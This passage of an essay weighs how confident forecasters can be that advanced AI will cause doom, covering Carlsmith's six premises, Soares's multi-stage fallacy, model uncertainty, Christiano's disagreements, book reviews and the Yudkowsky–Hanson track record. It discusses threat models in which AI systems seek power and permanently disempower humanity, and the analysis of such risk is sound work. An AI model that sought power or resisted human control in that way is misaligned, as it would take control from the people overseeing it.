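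In 2008, a reader complained that when people said outcomes other than foom were possible, Yudkowsky kept answering that foom was possible, as though this made it inevitable. Yudkowsky did test the strength of his predictions by asking himself what he knew and how he knew it, whether he worried about later having to write an excuse, and how indignant he would feel if events contradicted his analysis. The first question is useful to anyone, but the other two measure how sure he feels, and people who feel very sure are often wrong.

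### Conjunctive and disjunctive arguments

A conjunctive argument needs all its steps to be true, while a disjunctive argument needs only one. Yudkowsky's 2008 post quotes a passage about trial lawyers, who avoid offering a jury alternative motives for a defendant killing a colleague, such as money, jealousy or a blocked promotion. Listing several motives sounds weak, but it is more likely that at least one is right than that any particular one is.

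Forecasts of doom can have either form, and the choice greatly affects the answer. Suppose doom requires six independent steps, each with a probability of 80 per cent:

0.8^6 = 0.26

That gives a 26 per cent chance of doom. Now suppose survival requires five independent conditions, each with a probability of 60 per cent:

1 − 0.6^5 = 0.92

Although each step's probability looks moderate, a forecaster who lists what has to go wrong ends up fairly hopeful, while one who lists what has to go right ends up nearly certain of doom, at 92 per cent. Adding another step at the same probability lowers the first forecaster's estimate of doom to 21 per cent and raises the second's to 95 per cent.

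Soares prefers to list what must go right. His July 2022 post groups the requirements into the state of the world, the technical work and the organisations building AI. For instance, at least one leading organisation needs enough time to align its system before anyone else deploys a dangerous one. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under great pressure, and the team must not leak its methods.

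He assigns no probabilities to the items, so he didn't get his 90 per cent by multiplying them. He also concedes that the items trade off. A very good technical solution might make up for a badly run team, for example, so some of the requirements are helpful but not necessary.

MIRI staff often describe their case as disjunctive. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies the word to one part of that case, the claim that an AI able to do science and engineering can quickly outperform people. The AI might gain this advantage through speed, mathematical ability or something else, and any one of these might be enough. If there were five such ways, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of sufficing, the chance that at least one did would be 92 per cent.

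That is only one part of the argument for doom. The AI also has to acquire harmful goals, and people have to fail to stop it. If each of those had a 60 per cent chance, the combined chance would be 33 per cent. Similarly, the lawyer in Yudkowsky's example can offer three possible motives but still has to show that the defendant committed the murder.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known conjunctive estimate comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He considered whether the following would all be true by 2070:

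1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
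4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great harm, such as more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gave about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10 per cent. Both figures are for permanent human disempowerment, which counts as doom but doesn't require extinction. He also set aside other ways AI could cause a catastrophe, called his estimate "highly-unstable", and said he mainly hoped to make the arguments easier to discuss.

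An estimate like this is sensitive to small changes in the probability of each step. If six steps are equally likely, raising each from 61 to 68 per cent doubles the overall probability from 5 to 10 per cent.

Carlsmith's multiplication does not assume that the premises are independent. He judged each one on the condition that the earlier ones were true, and by the rules of probability

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*)

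This calculation is exact however strongly the premises depend on one another. If the 80 per cent figures in the earlier example were conditional in this way, 26 per cent would be the right answer even if the premises were not independent. But conditional probabilities are hard to judge, because a forecaster has to imagine a world where several surprising things have already happened and consider what else would then be likely.

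### Soares's objection

Soares thinks forecasters do this badly and calls the mistake the multi-stage fallacy, which Yudkowsky has also warned against. A person who wants to look reasonable gives each step a probability near one half, so an argument with *n* steps gets a probability of about 1 in 2^*n*. Six steps give about 1.5 per cent and three give 12.5 per cent. Soares observed that Carlsmith's 5 per cent is close to the geometric mean of these two figures.

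Soares's example of the fallacy is Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver, a statistician, divided the path to the nomination into stages and multiplied the probabilities of passing each one. Soares explains that whatever gets a candidate through the early stages may also help with the later ones, so the later probabilities should rise once the candidate has passed the early stages.

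Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a candidate is strong and would pass each of six stages with a probability of 95 per cent. Otherwise the candidate is weak and would pass each with a probability of 40 per cent. Before the race, the candidate has about a 51 per cent chance of passing any given stage, and multiplying that figure across all six gives a 1.8 per cent chance of passing them all. The correct figure is 15 per cent, because each pass makes it more likely that the candidate is strong. A candidate who has passed three stages is probably strong, and has an 82 per cent chance of passing the fourth.

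Soares tested the effect on himself. Carlsmith's appendix condenses the argument into three premises, to which Soares gave probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, for a product of 77 per cent. He gave the original six premises 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent without calculating the product first, and it came to 69 per cent. His answer fell by eight percentage points although his beliefs were the same. Carlsmith got about 5 per cent from both versions. He may have adjusted one to match the other, but the number of steps alone can't account for his low estimate.

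The larger disagreement is about the premises. Carlsmith says that many premises Soares puts above 90 per cent each have a significant chance of being false, and that these doubts add up. He also denies that every breakdown into steps is artificial. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you is conjunctive, and multiplying probabilities is the right way to assess it. Carlsmith thinks doom requires at least that advanced AI arrives, that alignment is hard and that people fail at it, and he thinks a reasonable person can doubt each of these separately.

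In his original comments, Soares had recommended breaking survival down in the same way. His example was that survival might require twenty more years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If those conditions have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival is 22.5 per cent. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. The example is a good way to test whether an estimate depends on treating survival or doom as the outcome that requires several conditions, and Carlsmith said he found it helpful.

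He also found its weakness, which is that people might survive without having all three. A research community that wasn't very competent might still solve an easy problem. The same objection applies to the calculation that gave 92 per cent. If humanity had a 25 per cent chance of surviving when at least one of the five conditions failed, the probability of doom would fall to 69 per cent. It would stay above 90 per cent only if that chance were below about 2.4 per cent.

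### What the steps have in common

When the probabilities are judged separately, the answer also depends on how far the steps share causes. In the middle column of the table, every step depends on one background fact that is equally likely to be true or false. For the steps to doom, that fact makes each one either 98 or 62 per cent likely, an average of 80. For the conditions for survival, it makes each one either 95 or 25 per cent likely, an average of 60. In the last column, either all the steps happen or none do.

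| Argument | Chance of doom if steps are independent | With one shared cause | If steps all happen or all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps to doom, 80% each | 26% | 47% | 80% |
| Five conditions for survival, 60% each | 92% | 61% | 40% |

Accounting for how events make one another more likely raises the estimated probability of doom when the events are steps to doom, and lowers it when they are conditions for survival. Anyone who objects that Carlsmith's steps support one another therefore has to make the same correction to a list of things that must go right.

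Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competently humanity behaves. He writes that listing more of them can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. His estimate of a more than 90 per cent chance of doom therefore depends on his being very confident that people won't handle AI much better than they seem to handle everything else. He supports this with the response to COVID-19, including the US government's ban on private testing. The pandemic is one case, though a large one, and Soares also has to allow for the chance that his whole model is mistaken.

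Carlsmith has to show that his doubts remain separate after the early premises have come true. He argues that the difficulty of alignment has no obvious connection with when AGI arrives or how well governments respond. But he accepts that some facts, including a fast takeoff, general incompetence, and Yudkowsky being right about many things, would affect several premises at once. He also said he was thinking of revising his fifth premise, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage might well be able to disempower everyone.

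Both lists can also leave out a premise that one side takes for granted. Under Soares's July 2022 post, a commenter called titotal objected that Soares never stated his assumption that an early AI with bad goals would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass. He pointed out that AlphaGo Zero overtook 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He admitted that this doesn't prove the same would happen in sciences that need data from the physical world. Defeating humanity would presumably need such data too.

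A Lawfare review of the 2025 book treats this as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. The other two are how hard alignment is and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The last question matters most for dependence, because an early disaster that people survived could improve research, regulation and caution all at once.

Soares thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a warning of that size probably won't occur. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he believes they wasted the pandemic. After the pandemic, he predicted that they would not even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling but answered that much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had provoked a strong reaction against nuclear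 power. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, he could imagine research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change people's minds, but thought such a specific outcome was unlikely.

Their disagreement here is partly the old one about foom. If AI improves gradually, dangerous but beatable systems have more time to appear, and people have more time to learn from them. If one system leaps far ahead within weeks, most of Soares's conditions could fail together. A forecaster who is unsure about foom should therefore be unsure about several steps at once. Someone certain of foom would still have to show that the system's goals would be fatal.

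## Can an argument that might be mistaken justify 99 per cent confidence?

Soares accepts that he can't be more confident of doom than he is that people will handle AI badly. Similarly, a forecaster can't be more confident in a conclusion than in the whole argument for it. Even a forecaster who reasons carefully to 99 per cent may have made a mistake. The chance of such a mistake is called model uncertainty.

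### Safety reports for particle colliders

The effect is easiest to see in arguments that a disaster is almost impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined physicists' reports on whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Suppose the calculated risk in a report is one in a billion. That figure holds only if the reasoning is sound. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reasoning is seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a flaw.

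An argument may be flawed in its calculation, its model or its background theory. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have listed radioactive decay among his uncertainties, because nobody knew then that it was warming the Earth.

One safety argument for the RHIC, a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, had about 30 steps and put the risk of a planet-destroying reaction below two in a billion per year. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the collider had run for five years. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but any observers would find that their own planet had survived. Tegmark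 and Bostrom's corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flawed argument had apparently reached the right conclusion.

Physicists have sometimes claimed far more than 99 per cent certainty. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at a conference. He could justify such a figure only if a relevant error in the physics were almost inconceivable or almost certain to be harmless.

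Ord and colleagues were writing about very low estimates, but they remark that doubt about an argument also lowers extremely high ones. They admit that their own argument might be flawed, but even someone who gave it only a 10 per cent chance of being right should raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), Scott Alexander, who now writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, applied the idea to high estimates as well. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Programmers introduce serious bugs far more often than once in a billion programs, so a reader with no other information should be much less sure than the model's output suggests. Alexander calls the model's probability the internal confidence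 and the reader's own probability the external confidence.

Alexander argues that a reader who started at about 50 per cent and moved only because of the model should go back towards 50 if the model is broken, since the reason for moving is gone. This applies even if a bug could just as easily have made the output too low. An argument with a 99 per cent chance of being sound can therefore reduce the probability that its conclusion is false by a factor of at most about a hundred, whatever number it produces.

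He allows an exception for lotteries. If Bob is one of a billion entrants, even someone who may have misunderstood the rules should put Bob's chance of winning at one in a billion. The organisers might have rigged the draw, but there is no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anybody else. One in a billion is the starting estimate here, so doubts about the argument give no reason to return to a less extreme figure.

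For doom, let *s* be the chance that the argument is sound, *d* the probability of doom if it is, and *f* the probability of doom if it is not. Then

P(doom) = *s*·*d* + (1 − *s*)·*f*

Suppose the argument has an 80 per cent chance of being sound and makes doom 99 per cent likely if it is. If doom is 20 per cent likely when the argument fails, the total probability of doom is 83 per cent. If doom is 90 per cent likely when the argument fails, the total is 97 per cent. The table keeps *d* at 99 per cent and changes the other two numbers.

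| Chance the argument is sound (*s*) | Total if *f* is 20% | Total if *f* is 50% | Total if *f* is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67.4% | 79.4% | 95.4% |
| 80% | 83.2% | 89.2% | 97.2% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 94.1% | 98.1% |
| 99% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 98.9% |

No total reaches 99 per cent, because each is a weighted average of *d* and a smaller *f*. Even if a sound argument made doom certain, the total would reach 99 per cent only if the chance that the argument is mistaken, multiplied by the chance of surviving if it is, were at most 1 per cent. For example, *f* would have to be at least 95 per cent if *s* were 80 per cent, and *s* would have to be at least 98 per cent if *f* were 50 per cent.

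A high *f* also makes the argument less important. Raising *s* from 80 to 90 per cent adds about eight percentage points to the probability of doom when *f* is 20 per cent, but less than one when *f* is 90 per cent. Someone with a very high *f* would expect doom almost as strongly without the argument, and needs some other reason to expect it. One possible reason is that doom is an antiprediction. Doom would then be the starting point, like Bob's long odds, and would remain so even if the argument failed. But that idea needs an agreed scale for goals, which it still lacks.

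Several independent arguments would be a better reason for such confidence. A safety study of the Large Hadron Collider used three in sequence, so that the second mattered only if the first failed, and the third only if both did. If three independent arguments each had an 80 per cent chance of being sound, and any one of them made doom certain, the chance that all three failed would be 0.8 per cent, which would justify 99 per cent confidence. But if all three also relied on one assumption with a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all three failed would rise to about 11 per cent. Arguments for doom tend to share assumptions, for example that people could not stop a hostile AI once it existed.

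### Do mistakes make an untested system safer?

The case for a high *f* starts from an analogy with engineering. Very few of the possible designs for a complicated machine would work, so a mistake in the plan is much more likely to break a machine that would have worked than to fix one that wouldn't. If AI safety is like this, someone who is confused about how AI works has no reason to expect the confusion to help.

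An AI might behave well in every ordinary test and fail when it became powerful enough for the failure to matter. Ord and colleagues describe several similar failures, though they use them to make a different point. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket exploded because of a leftover piece of code. For nine years, a search procedure in the standard Java libraries contained a bug that appeared only with very large lists.

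Some mistakes in a forecast of doom would leave the danger unchanged. Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which wins predictably through unpredictable moves. An opponent who wrongly guesses its next ten moves will still lose. Similarly, a wrong guess about which weapon an AI would choose would not make the AI less dangerous.

But builders' mistakes caused the accidents, whereas *f* concerns a mistake by the person predicting failure. If an engineer predicts that a bridge will fall and then finds an error in the calculation, there is one less reason to expect a collapse, though the builders may have made errors of their own. Similarly, a player who would lose to Stockfish whatever move it made next has a much better chance if the opponent turns out to be a beginner. The accidents are also a biased sample, because people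 are more likely to remember errors that caused disasters than ones that didn't, such as the flaw in the collider report.

The value of *f* therefore depends on which part of the argument fails. Suppose a mistake is equally likely to be about the speed of AI progress or about how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals. Doom would still be 70 per cent likely if the argument were wrong about speed, but only 10 per cent likely if it were wrong about goals. Then *f* is the average, 40 per cent. With *s* at 80 per cent and *d* at 99, the total probability of doom is 87 per cent.

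### Christiano's disagreements

The most detailed case for a lower *f* comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), a response to *AGI Ruin*, he lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. He thinks there is a good chance that AI will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, which counts as doom but needn't mean extinction. He also thinks people would have very little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful AI systems with the wrong goals were already running somewhere.

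Several points he agrees with support a fairly high *f*. He says no existing plan for alignment is especially likely to work without many revisions. He also thinks companies can probably sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it. And he accepts that if alignment turns out to be easy, people will probably have guessed wrongly about what makes it easy.

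Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky are mostly about what happens before an AI is powerful enough to take over. Yudkowsky stresses that people must succeed on the first attempt that matters. Christiano agrees, but thinks they can learn from earlier attempts, because researchers can study small models of alignment failures and find out which methods work. He also expects AI systems to generate ideas, find problems with them and speed up alignment research well before any system could overpower humanity. If he is right, people are safer than Yudkowsky's account implies, because it leaves out time and help they would have during this period.

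Christiano's twenty-first disagreement with Yudkowsky is that there may be many ways for alignment to succeed, just as there may be many ways for it to fail. Christiano specialises in cases where almost everything goes wrong, but he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival lies in easier cases. He thinks Yudkowsky readily imagines that a future AI will find some way round any obstacle, but doesn't give future researchers similar credit. This is a good objection to a high *f*. Unknown strategies count in the AI's favour because nobody can rule them out in advance, and unknown solutions count in humanity's favour for the same reason.

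Christiano also doubts Yudkowsky's evidence for *s*. Yudkowsky believes alignment is very hard largely because of his own experience working on it. Christiano points out that society has spent very little effort on the problem, and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems established fields routinely solve. He also prefers to compare training to animal breeding rather than natural selection, since breeders choose the traits they want. He thinks that if people had bred humans for friendliness, the results would probably be friendly within the present range of human abilities, though the process might stop working far beyond it.

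Christiano uses the word "overconfident" in five of the 27 disagreements. He doesn't offer a number of his own in place of Yudkowsky's confidence, and he says he gives no supporting arguments for most of his objections. The post therefore gives good reasons to think *f* is well below 99 per cent but can't show that it is as low as 20 per cent.

### Reviews of the 2025 book

The same dispute arose again in reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of them, with his replies, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One reviewer, Nostream, put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent and argued that any of several differences between AI and the book's account would be enough to lower the estimate. Mowshowitz objected that breaking one link in a dangerous chain doesn't mean things will probably be fine. Another reviewer, Steven Byrnes, rejected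 some of the book's steps but thought the other reasons for its conclusion were sufficient.

Two people could agree about every step and still reach very different estimates. Suppose the argument has five independent steps, each with an 85 per cent chance of being right, which gives it a 44 per cent chance of being sound. If *d*, the chance of doom if the argument is sound, is 99 per cent, a person who sets *f*, the chance of doom if it is unsound, at 10 per cent gets a total of about 50 per cent. A person who sets *f* at 80 per cent gets about 88 per cent, which is still below 99.

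They disagree most about how much foom matters. According to Zvi, Clara Collier thinks the book's argument needs a major jump in capability, because gradual progress would give people several attempts at alignment. In her review, *More Was Possible*, she complains that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. Zvi answers that the AI in the book's story doesn't foom, and that several competing AIs could be more dangerous than one because companies would have less time for safety. He thinks progress is so fast that people will effectively get one attempt, though with plenty of warning.

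One apparent mistake in Yudkowsky's account turned out to be good news. Jeffrey Ladish, replying to Collier, recalled Yudkowsky's old claim that AI would quickly cross the small gap between a village idiot and Einstein. AI systems have instead spent a meaningful amount of time in that gap, and researchers can use them to help with alignment. Zvi calls this a major source of hope, although he expects the period to last years, not decades. This is only one example, but it shows that correcting the argument can lower the estimate of risk.

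William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, raised the question of *f* more directly. In a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he describes the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, for example 1 to 40 per cent. He puts existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the definition. Neither range is an estimate of the chance of extinction. He is optimistic partly because he expects automated AI research to fit three to five years of progress into one, though he gives a much larger acceleration a 10 to 20 per cent chance.

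MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that current safety work will be insufficient, even with help from AI systems and extra time gained by controlling dangerous ones. Another commenter asked in return how anyone could be confident that it will be sufficient. It is reasonable to ask this of a company that wants to build the AI, because the company is imposing the risk. But the question doesn't support a doom estimate of 99 per cent, because someone who doesn't know whether the work will be enough should give both outcomes a substantial probability.

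Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommended the book in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* but was not persuaded of its thesis because it leaves out counterarguments he considers crucial. Rob Bensinger, who wrote the reply to MacAskill, told him that agreeing on the need for regulation and a possible halt mattered far more than whether the risk was 20 to 50 per cent or nearly certain. Shlegeris answered that the book emphasised the stronger claim. Bensinger may be right about policy, since a 20 per cent risk of everyone dying could be enough to justify stopping, but a risk of that size would not justify the book's title.

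### What disagreement should do to an estimate

Near-certainty is unusual even among people who know the arguments well and take the danger seriously. Zvi, who reviewed the book very favourably, agrees that its authors are overconfident. Such disagreement is evidence that someone is mistaken, but it doesn't indicate who.

*Epistemic modesty* (2017) considers two people who are equally intelligent and well informed and start from the same assumptions. One gives a claim an 80 per cent chance and the other 20. At least one has missed something, and each is equally likely to have done so. If they can't resolve the dispute, both should move to 50 per cent.

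Real disputes about doom are less symmetrical, and the result depends on how the two people average their estimates. If one says 99 per cent and the other says 10, the ordinary average is about 55 per cent, while averaging the log odds gives 77. If the first person instead says 99.99 per cent, the ordinary average hardly changes, but the log-odds average rises to 97. An ordinary average therefore limits how far one very confident person can pull the result. With a weighted version of it, someone whose own reasoning gave 99.9 per cent could stay at 99 only by giving their view about 99 times the weight of the sceptic's 10 per cent.

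Counting opinions would exaggerate the evidence, however, because people who have discussed the same arguments for years may make the same mistakes. MacAskill, for example, says he broadly shares a strategic picture with Christiano and Shlegeris. A person's own reasoning may also suggest a different probability from the one they believe after considering other people's views. *In defence of epistemic modesty* gives the example of someone who reaches 80 per cent "by my lights" but 60 per cent all things considered. It recommends publishing the first figure, because readers who combine several people's estimates would otherwise count some opinions twice. A published estimate of 99 per cent could be useful to those readers without being the right number to act on.

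In his 2014 essay *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, Holden Karnofsky argued for limiting the influence of uncertain arguments with extreme conclusions. A sequence thinker makes a best guess at each question in a chain and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A cluster thinker considers a decision from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions, so an uncertain perspective can't dominate just because its conclusion is more extreme. An uncertain argument that one charitable cause is 100,000 times as good as another would get no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times as good. Karnofsky thought sequence thinking was valuable for exploring ideas but preferred cluster thinking for making decisions.

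A cluster thinker assessing the risk of doom would weigh Yudkowsky's causal argument against the views of other researchers, past warnings of catastrophe and the record of difficult engineering projects. This would prevent a single mistake from producing 99 per cent confidence, but it would also prevent a correct argument from doing so, at least until other perspectives agreed. The cluster thinker also has to choose the perspectives and their weights, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference class.

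Yudkowsky attacked habitual deference, which he called modest epistemology, in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He advised people to ask whether those who disagree with them have both the knowledge and the incentive to be right. An amateur shouldn't expect to spot an underpriced share, because professionals who noticed it would already have bought it. But officials at the Bank of Japan had no such profit to gain from correcting a mistake, and Yudkowsky had been confident that the bank was creating too little money. The bank later changed its policy, and he took the stronger growth that followed as support for his view.

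Yudkowsky's test gives good reason to discount optimism from companies that profit by building AI, but much less reason to discount Christiano or Shlegeris, who work on preventing the same catastrophe and have studied his arguments closely. In the Japanese case, he was also siding with economists who already held his view, and everyone could observe what happened after the policy changed.

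## How good are the track records of Yudkowsky and Hanson?

During their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky made many predictions about how AI would develop before it surpassed people, and later events have tested some of them. Neither attached probabilities and deadlines to most of these predictions, so nobody can calculate a log score for either. Critics have reread the debate and judged whose picture of AI better matches what happened afterward.

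### 1a3orn's review

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn tried to avoid cherry-picking predictions by using a single document, the collected debate, which contains about 700 pages of blog posts, a live debate from 2011 and later summaries. 1a3orn considered only questions on which the next 15 years had produced strong evidence, and mostly used views that the two men had stated more than once. 1a3orn then asked who would have been more surprised by what happened, someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky. 1a3orn skimmed passages that seemed to contain no predictions and asked readers to point out anything missing.

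Five questions seemed fairly easy to judge:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as their designs become more alike | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI project help others much? | No | Yes | Hanson |
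| Do algorithms matter far more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

Cyc is a huge database of facts that people enter by hand, for example by linking "Bob" to "engineer" through the relation "works as". Hanson admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky suggested replacing every English word in it with a meaningless symbol and seeing what the program could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play just as well after such a change, but he thought Cyc would prove to know almost nothing about the real world. Language models have since far outperformed Cyc without using it. On brain emulation, 1a3orn gave Yudkowsky only a little credit, because both men had been very unsure about the timing.

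Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems could share knowledge, because every research group he saw at conferences had a different design. He thought even two AIs with the same design would form concepts that the other couldn't read. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many forms and then converge, as cars did after early experiments with steam. AI designs did converge. By 2023 developers used one type of neural network, the transformer, for most kinds of work, and an improvement to it could help with speech, text and images. Developers also routinely reused parts of one trained network in another.

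Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson thought AI advanced mainly when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. 1a3orn considers this a good description of how modern deep learning began. In 2012 the makers of AlexNet, a program that recognises images, used graphics chips to train a much larger network than before in about a week. The computing power that developers used for training then doubled every six months until 2020, a 65,000-fold increase.

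More recent evidence makes this verdict less one-sided. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. But it adds that algorithmic progress has depended on growth in computing power, which makes the two hard to separate. Yudkowsky has also said that recent results needed so much computing because of the researchers' limitations, not because of a basic fact about computer science. If so, his claim about desktops was about what is possible and could still be true, but it was a poor guide to what developers would do.

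1a3orn judged other questions too unclear to award to either man, including how much an AI needs the knowledge people have accumulated. Hanson thought it needed a great deal, and Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could skip much of it. Yudkowsky claimed support from AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go in 2017 without studying human games. Hanson answered that he had always expected narrow tools to be able to do this. Language models, which are much less narrow, learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

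They also disagreed about how AI would be developed. Yudkowsky thought it would come from a few deep insights, perhaps about ten, while Hanson expected thousands of small ones. 1a3orn leaned towards Hanson because the head of OpenAI had described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. A commenter replied that the main idea behind the transformer was very simple, and that most of the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from more computing power and the engineering needed to use it.

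1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better overall, though a reader who weighted the questions differently could call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. Hanson won by only three questions to two, and two of his wins were nearly the same, since both followed from AI designs becoming more alike.

1a3orn also thought the results supported Hanson's rule of relying on well-tested concepts. Hanson used ordinary economics to predict that designs would converge and improvements would spread, while Yudkowsky based his low estimate of the hardware needed on untested ideas about evolution and brains. But the support is modest, because Hanson's belief in accumulated knowledge also led him to overrate Cyc, so he still needed good judgment about how a well-tested concept applied to AI.

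### Did the review read Hanson correctly?

Several commenters thought 1a3orn had been too generous to Hanson. One pointed out that developers mostly train each new model from scratch, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. Another doubted that two language models could exchange knowledge unless one learned from the other's output. 1a3orn had mentioned that people can average the numbers inside two related image generators and get a working mixture of both. This also works for some language models, but generally only if they share an early stage of training. So Hanson was clearly right that methods would spread between projects, but it is less clear whether he was right that knowledge would pass between finished systems.

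A more serious objection was that Hanson's view seemed to rule out deep learning altogether. The commenter who raised it thought Hanson had expected developers to engineer many different skills separately, and that this was why he liked Cyc. Some of Hanson's own words support this reading. In a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), Zack Davis quoted Hanson's prediction that AIs would be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing, but the opposite happened. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" that someone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design.

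Davis's quotations show that Hanson was only partly right about accumulated knowledge. He correctly predicted that AI would need a vast amount of knowledge, but he expected people to write it down for the machines in a special format. The systems that succeeded instead learned from text that people had written for one another.

### Did Yudkowsky come off better?

In a 2021 discussion with Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky claimed that later events had shown him to be closer to the truth than Hanson in their debate. He also said that deep learning had scaled up and generalised sooner than he had argued it would. On his account, Hanson expected AI to need separate training for many fields, Yudkowsky expected a complex general design, and GPT-3 turned out to be simpler and more general than Yudkowsky had predicted. He therefore thought that both of them had been wrong in the same direction, but Hanson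 by more.

Yudkowsky remembered telling Hanson that people can design cars even though the brain has no special region for it. 1a3orn searched the collected debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. Yudkowsky did predict in the debate that an AI with human-level ability in one difficult field would be able to learn many others, but that isn't the same as predicting that a simple design would produce such broad ability.

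His remark about deep learning is partly an admission of error. He was right that general systems were possible, but he had pictured a small team working in a basement until it had an AI that could rewrite its own code. Before anything like that happened, many companies spent years building and selling useful general systems that could not yet take over the world. The early arrival of general ability supports his view of intelligence but counts against his picture of how AI would develop.

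Christiano made a similar distinction in a comment on Jotto999's post. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on general optimism about AI and on whether developers would build general systems or separate ones for each field. But the debate was about whether a small group could suddenly take over the world, and AI projects had become billion-dollar businesses. He thought a takeover by nine people looked, if anything, less likely than it had in 2008.

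Oliver Habryka, who works on the LessWrong site, disagreed. He recalled that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2, and he expected teams of about ten to keep producing leading work. Christiano replied that GPT-2 had been nowhere near taking over the world. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and Habryka accepted that this was evidence against his view. A small team could still do something remarkable with much better tools, but the trend was towards larger projects.

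Christiano most harshly criticised Hanson's forecast that human-level AI was about 300 years away. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability, then extrapolated. Melanie Mitchell, for instance, reported 5 per cent progress in 20 years on reasoning by analogy, a rate at which the whole distance would take 400 years. In 2022 Christiano gave one of OpenAI's models ten puzzles of the kind she had used, and judged that it got nine right. In this case, Hanson seems to have been wrong to assume both that experts could tell what fraction of the way they had come and that progress would continue at the same rate.

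Davis warned that an exercise like this is not a forecasting record. People can explain afterwards why events were less surprising on their view almost as easily as they can rationalise the view itself. Jotto999 had complained that Yudkowsky implied he had a good record without making forecasts that anyone could score. The same standard has to apply to his failures. One reader objected that Jotto999 refused to count Yudkowsky's qualitative successes as a "track record" but welcomed a critic's list of his qualitative mistakes.

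### Garfinkel's critique

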